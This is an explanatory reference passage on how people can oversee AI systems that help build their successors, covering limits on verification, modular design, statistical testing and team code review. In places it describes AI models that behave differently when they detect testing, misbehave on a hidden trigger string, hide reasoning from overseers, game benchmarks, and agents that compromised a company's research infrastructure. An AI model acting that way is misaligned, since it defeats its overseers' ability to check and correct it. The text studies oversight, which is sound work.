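The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the parent can't have this principle. A system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. The parent can therefore trust the child's proof that a particular action is safe only if it could have proved this itself, so it is back to checking actions one by one. It could give the child weaker rules than its own and prove those trustworthy, but the grandchild would then need weaker rules still, and designers want the opposite from successive generations of AI. Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle, but no complete solution.

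Löb's theorem doesn't stop human developers from approving a successor, because they don't require proof before they trust something. But they face a looser version of the same problem when an AI system proposes a new training method and also supplies the argument that the method is safe. People who can't follow the argument have to trust the system in order to accept it, and the system's trustworthiness may be in question. They need some evidence that doesn't come from the system.

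The Deep Blue example also depends on the engineers having written the program's aim into it themselves, but nobody can read a modern AI model's aims, if it has any, in its weights. The most useful abstract reason for approving a model would be that it is trying to do the right thing, and this is the reason developers have the most trouble establishing.

### Proofs that checking is impossible

Some researchers argue that the search for such reasons must fail. They usually start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers yes-or-no questions about what programs do, as opposed to what their code looks like. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

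Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose somebody has a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. Take any program, P, and write a new program, Q, with two steps:

1. Run P in a sealed simulation until it finishes.
2. Harm people.

Q does harm only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

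The argument is valid, but it applies only to a checker that has to handle every possible program. Developers can choose which programs to accept. It's easy to prove that a program that counts to ten and stops will finish, even though Turing showed that no general method can decide this for every program. A more limited checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and a company could refuse to run anything marked "don't know". Engineers who want a guarantee write software in a restricted style that makes proof possible, and have produced machine-checked proofs for some real systems.

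For a neural network on its own, the main obstacle to checking its behavior is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. A network that reads a limited amount of text and computes for a limited number of steps always finishes, so in principle one could test it on every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of just 1,000 fragments. Turing's problem returns once the network becomes an agent that can write and run its own programs.

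So the impossibility proofs don't rule out a safe design that comes with a proof. But there are reasons to doubt that anyone can build a competitive AI system this way. Training favours networks that perform well, whether or not people can prove anything about them. A company that accepted only provable designs might have to give up most of its systems' abilities, while its competitors did not. A proof also needs an exact statement of what it must prove. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "harm" has a clear meaning, but nobody has defined harm to people in a form that a computer could check.

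In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that some decisions by advanced AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable to people. A complete account of a decision involving billions of weights would be about as hard to follow as the network itself, and any shorter account would leave something out.

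That is true, but people manage with incomplete explanations of nearly everything. A map leaves out most of a city, and a visitor can still use it to find the station. The omissions matter if they include something the overseer needed to know. An honest summary of an AI system's reasoning might safely skip the arithmetic, but a system that was hiding something would leave out the important part. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't help an overseer tell these cases apart.

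In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy asks what it would mean to control an AI fully. One of his arguments is the paradox of an AI ordered to "Disobey!", which can't carry out the order without also breaking it. This shows that nothing can follow every conceivable order, but that is also true of human employees, and managers can still supervise them.

A better argument uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally brakes in the middle of the motorway. A car that uses some judgement waits for a safe place, and one that uses more infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives on to the next service station. In the extreme case, the car infers without any order that the passenger needs exercise, and stops at a gym. As the car uses more judgement, the passenger may well be better off, but has less say over what happens. Yampolskiy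 concludes that people can't have both complete control and complete safety. Oversight of AI development doesn't require either to be complete, but developers do have to decide how much interpretation to allow, and an agent that works for hours on a one-sentence request does a lot of interpreting.

### When checking is easier than creating

The most hopeful argument for approving what one doesn't understand is that checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that

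193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm his result in an afternoon, without trusting him or knowing how he found it. A fully written-out mathematical proof can be checked in the same way, because a reader or a computer can verify each step even if nobody would have thought of the argument.

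*AI human oversight*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Zhu, Lu and colleagues, uses the term "solve-verify asymmetry" for the difference between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking the solution. Either can be greater. An AI system may write a report in seconds that takes a person days to fact-check. The post also separates checks on a system before use from checks on each thing the system produces. A factory can establish in advance that a robot arm will stay inside its work area, but nobody can test a diagnostic tool on every possible patient. For the diagnostic tool, the post recommends that it show its evidence and confidence, and that a doctor make the final decision each time.

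That works for a doctor with a manageable number of patients. It is much less practical for AI development, where one company's agents make over a billion decisions a month. People there have to do most of their checking in advance, on the design, where the asymmetry often works against them. Once someone has found an input that makes a model behave badly, anyone can confirm the flaw by trying it. But no single test can confirm that no such input exists, because that claim covers every possible input.

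Rare flaws show how quickly this becomes expensive. If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails once in a million cases has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a model making a billion decisions a month could fail up to 1,000 times a month.

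The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Thompson's circuit passed its tests perfectly at laboratory temperature. If a model misbehaves only when it is given a particular string of twelve letters, random testing would almost certainly miss that string, because there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities. A model that could detect testing might pass any number of tests and still act differently afterwards.

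Checking is also hard when the goal has no good measure. Developers can train a small model with a new method and test whether its arithmetic improves. They have no comparable test for whether a model gives people good advice about their lives, because the effects may take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as good. User ratings only measure whether people liked the advice. Even with a clear score, a method that succeeds in testing may not work on the models that matter, as Anthropic found in its experiment on supervising stronger models.

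According to the same post, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people should judge an AI system's output by its stated reasons instead of trying to follow its internal computations. For example, if a chess program's stated reason for a move is that it gains control of the centre, a player could assess that by looking at the board. This approach is sensible where people can verify the reasons independently. But if a model's stated reason for a change to its training code is that the change will make its successor more honest, people have no comparable way to check, and the plausibility of the explanation is weak evidence that it is true. People might find the explanation's weak points by using other AI systems to argue against it.

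### The understanding that responsibility requires

Courts and the public will also want to know who is responsible for a design that nobody fully understood. Philosophers have worked on this question mainly for autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that human control must meet to support responsibility.

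The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

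Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why tracking can fail without anyone noticing. They distinguish "proximal" reasons, which concern the immediate action, from "distal" ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or give way and still ignore the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. An AI agent that writes training code could respond to every request to fix an error while steadily raising a benchmark score in ways that worsen what its developers wanted the benchmark to measure. A reviewer who checked the changes one at a time would find each reasonable.

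Human organisations deal with distal reasons partly through training and shared experience. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and the answer is usually informative. Baum and colleagues point out that talking to an AI agent may not change how it behaves. They propose that people write down the agent's rules and values, and when it should call in a human, before it starts, then inspect its records afterwards and revise the instructions. The people in charge would remain answerable for what the agent did even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The proposal is meant for everyday uses of agents, such as answering a professor's email. Inspection is harder in AI development because it requires judging research.

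Neither condition requires anyone to explain each weight in a network. Tracing requires knowledge of a system's abilities and effects, which is closer to what a pilot knows about an aircraft than to what its engine designer knows. This is still a demanding standard, because it includes knowing where the system stops being reliable. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to be spread among operators, subject experts, developers and compliance officers. That is sensible for large systems, but it could cause tracing to fail, because a company might have several people who each understand a part and no one who understands what the whole system can do.

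Thompson couldn't explain his circuit, but he knew a good deal about how it had evolved. He knew that evolution could exploit any physical quirk of the chip, and he had seen signs that it did. He therefore suspected that the circuit might depend on the exact piece of silicon, and tested it somewhere else. AI developers need similar knowledge of the data, rewards and experiments behind a model so that they know which failures to look for. They can no longer assume they have this knowledge when AI agents choose the data, write the reward code and run the experiments.

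## Dividing a design into modules that people can check

Engineers usually deal with a design that is too big for one person by dividing it into modules. A module is a part that people can work on separately, and its interface is the set of rules by which other parts may use it. A programmer who needs an exchange rate can get it from a currency module without knowing where the module looks it up. If AI developers could divide their designs this way, people could check every part even if nobody understood the whole. How well this works depends on how much the modules affect each other in ways their interfaces don't describe.

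### Fewer links to understand

Take a design with 1,000 parts, any two of which might affect each other. The number of possible links is

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500.

The parts can be grouped into 20 modules of 50, with a single interface between each pair of modules. Each module then has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 possible links inside it, which makes 24,500 for all 20. The 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 interfaces between modules bring the total to 24,690, about a twentieth of what it was. The engineer in charge of one module has its 1,225 internal links and 19 interfaces to consider, or 1,244 in all.

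Smaller modules would make that engineer's job easier still. With 100 modules of ten parts, each engineer would face 45 internal links and 99 interfaces. But somebody also has to make sure the interfaces fit together, and there would be 4,950 of them instead of 190.

The saving depends on the assumption that 190 interfaces replace all 475,000 possible links between parts in different modules. If just 1 per cent of those links exist anyway, the design has 4,750 hidden links that nobody is looking for, about 25 for every pair of modules.

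Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave reasons to think that the assumption is often roughly true. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the parts within each subsystem affect each other strongly and the subsystems affect each other only weakly. His example was a building with perfect outer insulation, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, differences within a room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures almost completely. Someone studying one room needs to know only the average temperature of the room next door, not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

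Simon thought such systems were common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts and whose customers keep phoning. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a bigger unit, and so on. If each man has a 1 per cent chance of a call while adding a part, Tempus completes a watch in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora completes a unit in 0.99¹⁰ of his, or about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the exact figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon's shortcut undercounts the work in Hora's successful attempts. A reviewer who has to keep a whole design in mind at once is in much the same position as Tempus.

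The parable gives little reason to expect separable parts in a trained neural network, though. Training adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and each step keeps most of what the earlier ones achieved. An interruption therefore undoes almost no progress, so stable units don't have the advantage they have in the parable. Simon pointed out that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He added that if important complex systems without this structure exist, they may largely escape our understanding.

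### Where to draw the boundaries

Dividing a design helps only if people put the boundaries in the right places. The computer scientist David Parnas demonstrated this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) by comparing two ways of dividing a program into modules. The program makes a keyword index, in which readers can look up a title by any of its words. For "War and Peace", it also produces "and Peace War" and "Peace War and", then sorts the entries for all titles alphabetically.

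Most programmers would have made each step a module, with one each to read, rotate, sort and print the titles, plus one to run the others in order. These modules share tables in the computer's memory, so every programmer has to know exactly how the tables store the text. Parnas instead gave each module a decision to hide from the rest. One module stores the text, and the others can call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five, so their programmers don't need to know how it stores the text. This principle is called information hiding.

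If the programmers later want to store one character in each unit of memory instead of four, they have to change every module in the step-by-step design but only one in the information-hiding design. The tables that the step-by-step design's printing module uses also make sense only to someone who knows how the other modules filled them in, so Parnas concluded that people could understand that design only as a whole. He thought the information-hiding design avoided this problem, but he called this a subjective judgement. His main example was also a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two.

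Parnas noted that many of the systems people cited as problem cases were already highly modular. The fact that agents wrote a system in modules is therefore not much reassurance by itself, and a reviewer should ask which details of each module the other modules do not depend on.

Information hiding can also slow a program down, because the computer keeps switching between modules. Parnas suggested a tool that would merge the finished modules into fast code, though the boundaries between them might no longer be visible in the result. An AI agent that rewrites training code for speed could also obscure these boundaries. Reviewers would then need to keep the readable version and confirm, for example with a machine-checked proof, that the fast version does the same thing.

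### Rules for people who weren't there

In their book *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied these ideas to the computer industry. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes hidden modules, whose designers can make choices without affecting other modules, from visible modules, which contain the "design rules" that everyone else must obey. Baldwin told The Innovation Show that a design rule is an explicit constraint that lets people who had no part in the original design make something compatible with it. IBM's System/360 computers are the classic example. Customers had been refusing to buy faster machines because they would have had to rewrite their software for each one. IBM shut a group of engineers in a Connecticut motel until they had worked out rules that would let the same software run on later machines.

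Such rules are also useful to AI agents, since an agent that starts a new session usually had no part in the original design either. The rules also help people decide what to check first. In the example above, a mistake in a design rule can affect all twenty modules, rather than just one as with a mistake inside a hidden module. A company that can't review everything should therefore have people write or check the rules and the 190 interfaces before they look at the 24,500 internal links.

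Clark and Baldwin value a hidden module partly as an option, in the financial sense, because designers can try several versions and replace a poor one later without redesigning the rest. Reviewers could use the same option to reject a module they can't make sense of and ask for a plainer one. This is much harder when the part they don't understand runs through the whole design.

Modules also let people work in parallel, which *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists among the main purposes of modularity. But parallel work has a drawback for oversight, because agents can write 20 modules simultaneously while a reviewer still reads them one at a time.

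### AI development as a collection of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed proposal for keeping advanced AI modular. At the time, many safety researchers expected the danger to come from a single AI agent that would rewrite itself until it far surpassed people. Drexler argued that AI could improve just as fast through ordinary research and development, with AI systems doing more and more of the separate tasks.

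Drexler called each such system a service. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, and then stops. AI development also consists of bounded tasks, including interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing it, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. Some services would develop others, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted. He named this model Comprehensive AI Services. AI technology would improve recursively, but no single system would have to improve itself or have goals beyond its task.

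Drexler accepted that the individual services might be neural networks that nobody could interpret. People would control them at the boundaries between services. They could limit the information that a service receives, clear its memory between tasks, test it separately, and have rival services criticise its work. They could also monitor which other services it uses. A system that organises food production would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins ought to set off an alarm. Drexler also expected competition to help, because effort spent on anything but the task is wasted, so well-optimised components would have no spare capacity for plans to dominate the world.

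He also argued that human oversight need not slow any of this down, because people can be involved in several ways:

- Participation means that people act inside the development process, for example by approving each step, so the process may have to wait for them.
- Guidance means that they set its objectives and assess the results.
- Monitoring means that they watch such things as the flow of information, the use of computing power and the abilities of finished components, and intervene if something looks dangerous.

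According to Drexler, guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so the loop can run at full speed. He limited this argument to basic research, such as work on better algorithms and training methods, because he thought its products need not affect the outside world directly. Applications do affect the world, but he saw human involvement as part of developing them, since developers have to find out what people want.

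An example shows the argument's appeal and its drawback. Suppose AI agents run one experiment an hour, and a person needs four hours to review each. If the agents wait for approval after each experiment, 20 experiments take 100 hours. If the agents carry on during the reviews, the experiments take 20 hours, but the person has reviewed only four by then. The agents have built the other 16 on results that nobody has examined. People can keep up with the agents this way only if they can recognise problems from much less than a full review.

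The boundary between basic research and the outside world also looks weaker than it did in 2019. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure did so while still in development. The company's two-week pause in training shows that monitoring causes delays when it finds something serious.

### Tasks that don't come apart

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler at length and remained sceptical. His main objection, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), was that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single powerful agent.

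Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide into separable parts, and used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he went along. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another to write up.

Ngo allowed that advanced AI might have modules, but he thought that training would find better ways to divide up the work than people could, so developers who insisted on interfaces that people had specified, or even just ones that people could understand, would fall behind. Modules that people can't understand don't provide the same safety. Ngo pointed out that each lobe of the brain could be called a service, but the lobes together still make a person with open-ended goals.

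Ngo also worried about whatever would coordinate the services. To combine them well for any new task, a coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler could reply that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services, but that again leaves open whether such an arrangement can compete.

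Language models soon gave Ngo's side some support. Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4's release, and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, and he now thought people would probably build such agents. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a team of focused ones. Developers were giving general models narrow roles through extra training and instructions, and he thought the models' generality made this easier. As for overseeing very fast recursive research, he noted that such research hadn't happened yet.

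AI companies' practice in 2026 does not fully match either prediction. Their agents often work in teams and exchange much of their work in ordinary English and code, which people can read. So interfaces that people can understand have turned out more competitive than Ngo expected. But copies of the same general model often fill many of the roles, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Drexler's alarm for the food system is also less useful when the planner is a general model, because the planner may be able to do the chemistry itself without calling another service.

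### Modules around the model

Engineers can put inspectable modules around a model they can't inspect. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that the reliability of AI agents depends chiefly on this arrangement, and illustrates it with a hypothetical agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

When a battery overheats, a language model suggests a cause and proposes a response. A separate module checks the proposal against known types of failure and company policy. Another converts the proposal into commands in a fixed format, and an "execution gateway" checks those commands and tries them in a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, a safety supervisor allows the agent to reduce the vehicle's power, which operators can reverse later, and alerts staff. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person. The system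 records each step so engineers can replay it.

This helps with oversight. Suppose the gateway accepts only reversible reductions in power, up to a fixed limit. A reviewer who has checked the gateway, which is ordinary software, knows that the agent can't use it to send a more drastic command, whatever happens inside the language model. But the evidence for the broader claim is thin. Nowaczyk uses the battery agent as an illustration, not to compare failure rates with and without the extra modules.

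The approach also suits battery maintenance better than AI research, where the risk comes from legitimate output that the gateway is meant to let through. A gateway can stop a research agent from starting an expensive training run or reaching the internet, but it can't do much about a bad idea in an acceptable format. For example, a change to the training data may satisfy every rule about file types and permissions and still make the next model less honest.

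Baldwin also thinks of AI agents as modules, and told The Innovation Show that companies will have to map the tasks in their workflows and what passes between them. Most have never done this. An AI company that skips this step won't know which interfaces to check.

### Modules inside the model

A network trained end to end, with training adjusting all of its weights together to improve the final output, has no designed interfaces between the parts that do different jobs. Its layers look like modules on a diagram, but in a typical language model, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds its results to that list for later layers to use. The list is similar to the common tables in Parnas's step-by-step design, except that training determined its format and nobody wrote it down.

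Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, because most experts are unused at any given moment. Training also determines what the router does, so the experts don't necessarily specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry. The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of layers. If a layer sends each fragment to two of its eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs, and across 32 such layers there are about 10⁴⁶ possible routes.

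*RouterInterp* (2026) studies these models partly in the hope of learning what to look for in ordinary networks, where researchers have struggled to find natural modules, partly because nobody is sure what form they would take. *Position* (2026), which proposes that AI systems should learn to generate network weights, is more optimistic. It cites studies in which networks formed coherent sub-circuits and particular skills depended on small subsets of the weights, but adds that the boundaries between modules don't follow the layout of the weights in any simple way. Both papers could be right, since a network may have modules whose boundaries are hard for an inspector to find.

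People may also be able to find a part without being able to remove it. A researcher might be able to tell from a network's activity that it is doing arithmetic, but find no set of weights that can be switched off to stop only the arithmetic. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examines this problem in three open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights, by recording their activity and blocking parts of it. It concludes that the granularity of the training data determines how modular the weights are. This is encouraging because people can choose the training data, but the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

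Other researchers try to create modules during training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides the neurons in a layer into blocks. It changes what training rewards so that each input uses only one block and every block gets a share of the inputs. Developers choose the blocks but not what each one does, so an overseer would know which block had handled an input but would still have to work out what that block's inputs had in common.

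*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives people more say. Its method, called GRAM, starts with a core module for general knowledge and adds a module for each capability that developers want to keep separate. Developers label the training data, and the label determines which weights each batch of examples may change. In terms of the simple training rule from the beginning of this reference, the update becomes

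w ← w − η · m · ∇L(w),

where m is 1 for every weight that the batch may change and 0 for all the others. If a developer labels a set of texts as virology, for example, the updates from those texts can go to a virology module. The developer could later switch that module on for approved laboratories and leave it off for everyone else. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router, so each module corresponds to a category that people chose.

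The paper reports that this isolates capabilities, with results averaged over three training runs. If developers switch on extra modules at random too often during training, the model can get worse in general because the modules interfere with each other.

GRAM gives developers a way to limit what a model can do without fully understanding how the model does it. But the method depends on the labels, and much of the knowledge that would help someone misuse virology is ordinary biology, which belongs in the core. It also needs a category of data to separate. Developers can collect texts about viruses, but they have no comparable collection of texts that would teach a model to deceive its overseers, so they can't easily confine deception to a module and switch it off.

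### When every module passes and the whole fails

A design can fail even when each of its modules does what it should. Clark's example on The Innovation Show was the Chevrolet Vega, a small car from a company used to making big ones. Its engineers had decades of unwritten knowledge about how to fit components together under the hood of a large car, but much of it didn't apply to a small one. On the test track, the Vega shook so violently that fasteners sheared off. The engineers had never written down the dependencies between components as interfaces because they hadn't needed to for large cars.

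Some researchers hope to rule out such failures by proving something about each module and combining the results. In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) present modularity as a key to trustworthy systems and demonstrate it on a model of a shop's refund department. Its six modules receive a claim, choose an employee to decide it, possibly replace that employee, decide the claim, and inform the customer of an approval or a rejection. Only certain employees may handle each product, and nobody may decide their own claim. Fettke and Reisig show what each module leads to, and combine these steps to argue that every claim is eventually approved or rejected.

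Fettke and Reisig's structured version is much easier to follow than the single tangled diagram they start from. But the module that chooses an employee can act only if a suitable one is free, and the final conclusion of their argument leaves that condition out. If only one employee may handle claims about toasters and she returns a toaster herself, the rules forbid her to decide the claim and allow nobody else to. The claim then waits forever, even though every module has followed its rules. Fettke and Reisig say that a full theory is still to come, and for now their evidence is this one small case. It shows how easily a condition can be left out when modules are combined, even when experts write the argument out.

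Ordinary errors also add up. If each of 20 modules works 99 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all 20 work at once only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). Teams of AI agents can do worse, because one agent may accept another's small mistake as fact and build on it. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend assessing the links between agents as well as each agent. They surveyed work on power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks, and found similar gaps in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and too little human oversight of the agents. The survey is thus stronger evidence that engineers need such checks than that anyone has made them work.

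The problem is especially awkward in AI training, because otherwise separate modules all affect the same weights. Suppose one agent writes a data filter that removes unhelpful answers, including many "I don't know" answers. Another agent writes a scoring rule that gives full marks for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer. A reviewer could reasonably approve each one, but together they train the model to guess confidently, because few "I don't know" answers remain in the data and a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer.

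The files for the filter and the scoring rule may never refer to each other, so a review of the code's interfaces wouldn't reveal the connection. The number of possible connections grows quickly as components are added. The thousand or so training environments that one employee described at the Georgetown workshop have about 499,500 possible pairs, like the thousand parts at the start of this section. Dividing them into folders with tidy interfaces makes them easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of ways they can interact inside the model.

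Developers can look for these interactions by leaving out part of the training, training the model again and comparing the results. With a thousand environments, leaving out each one in turn would take a thousand training runs, and leaving out every pair would take 499,500. Nobody could afford that many runs with a large model. Developers could instead use a small model to test the pairs that seem most likely to cause trouble, though the results might not hold for the full-sized model.

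## Review by teams

If one engineer reviews a data filter and another reviews the scoring rule, each might approve their part. If they compared notes, one of them might see that the two parts together train a model to guess. A team can take responsibility for a design that no single member fully understands if someone understands each part and the members tell each other what matters about their parts. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would hold teams to this kind of collective standard. Software engineers have studied team review since the 1970s, so there is some evidence about how many errors it catches.

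### Formal inspection

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan described a strict inspection procedure he had introduced at IBM. A team normally had four members: the programmer who designed the program, the one who coded it, a tester, and a moderator. The moderator had to be a competent programmer but didn't need to be an expert on the program, and preferably came from an unrelated project.

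Each member first studied the material alone, with a checklist of errors that recent inspections had found. Then the team met, and one member, usually the coder, explained the design in their own words so the designer could hear whether the coder had misunderstood anything. The others asked questions, and the moderator wrote down each error but stopped the group from discussing how to fix it. Meetings lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator then had to make sure the authors resolved every issue. If the fixes changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

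The insurance company Aetna tried this in 1975 on a program of 4,439 lines. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, and the programmers' own tests found another eight. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so Fagan calculated that inspection had caught 82 per cent of the errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, against a forecast of 62. In a systems programming case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors. Fagan also compared inspections with "walk-throughs", looser meetings run by the person who wrote the material. In later testing, the inspected code had 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines than the code reviewed in walk-throughs.

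These are good results, but they come from a few projects described by the method's inventor, who cautioned that they weren't representative of every situation. The 82 per cent also leaves out any errors still unnoticed after six months.

Inspection also takes a lot of time. For systems code, Fagan allowed one hour of preparation per 125 lines and one hour of meeting per 150 lines. At those rates, four people would need about 94 hours of combined work to inspect 1,600 lines, the daily output of one engineer in the earlier calculation of reading time. At Aetna's much faster rates, they would still need about 21 hours. A company whose engineers produced that much code would have time to fully inspect only the most critical parts, such as the design rules.

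### Understanding the change

Most companies now use a lighter kind of review, in which colleagues read a change on their own screens and leave comments. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They interviewed 17 developers and testers and watched them review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

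Forty-four per cent of the programmers named finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, more than named any other reason. Yet only 14 per cent of the comments were about defects. Of those 78 comments, 65 were about errors in logic, such as a wrong condition, six were about high-level problems and five were about security. Twice as many comments suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to read as pointed out defects. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on the formatting and miss security issues in the same code.

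Reviewers may have made few comments about defects because the code had few. But the interviews suggested that reviewers often didn't understand a change well enough to find deeper problems. Many said the hardest part of the job was understanding the change, especially why the author had made it. In the survey, 91 per cent said they needed longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82 per cent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually more detailed and more likely to catch subtle defects.

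Bacchelli and Bird therefore advised teams to spread knowledge of the code more widely. They pointed out that if the author of a change is the only expert on the code, there is nobody to review the change. When an AI agent writes the change, a team may have no human expert on it.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether reviewers' involvement affects the finished software. They examined four releases of three large open-source systems: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release, and used regression to separate the effect of review from other predictors of defects, such as a component's size, complexity and earlier defects.

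They estimated that components had up to two extra defects if many changes had skipped review, and up to five if reviewers had barely taken part. The share of changes reviewed made a significant difference in only two of the four releases. A company that requires approval for every change may therefore gain little unless the approvers take an active part in the review. In a follow-up, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality.

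This evidence is correlational. Teams that discuss changes thoroughly may be more careful in other ways that the regression didn't control for, so forcing a careless team to write more comments might not help.

### When reviewers miss the same things

Suppose each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the defects in a design, and whether one reviewer spots a defect has no bearing on whether another does. Each reviewer then misses 70 per cent, and the share that four of them find together is

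1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent.

Now suppose that half the defects are invisible to everyone on the team, perhaps because they involve mathematics that nobody there has studied. Each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the other half, which is still 30 per cent of the total. But four reviewers now find only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49 per cent.

Ten reviewers would find 97 per cent of the defects in the first case, but in the second they could never find more than 50 per cent.

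A team may not notice that some defects are invisible to all its reviewers. A standard way to estimate the total number of defects is to compare two reviewers' lists, because a large overlap suggests that few defects remain. If a design has 100 defects, half of them invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer finds 30 of the rest, an average of 18 will be on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is then 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. Together the reviewers have found 42 different defects, so they would conclude that they had caught 84 per cent of the total when they had caught 42 per cent.

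The best-known evidence that people share blind spots comes from a programming experiment. Some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program independently, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

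*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

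Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete grasp of geometry, not the instructions. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

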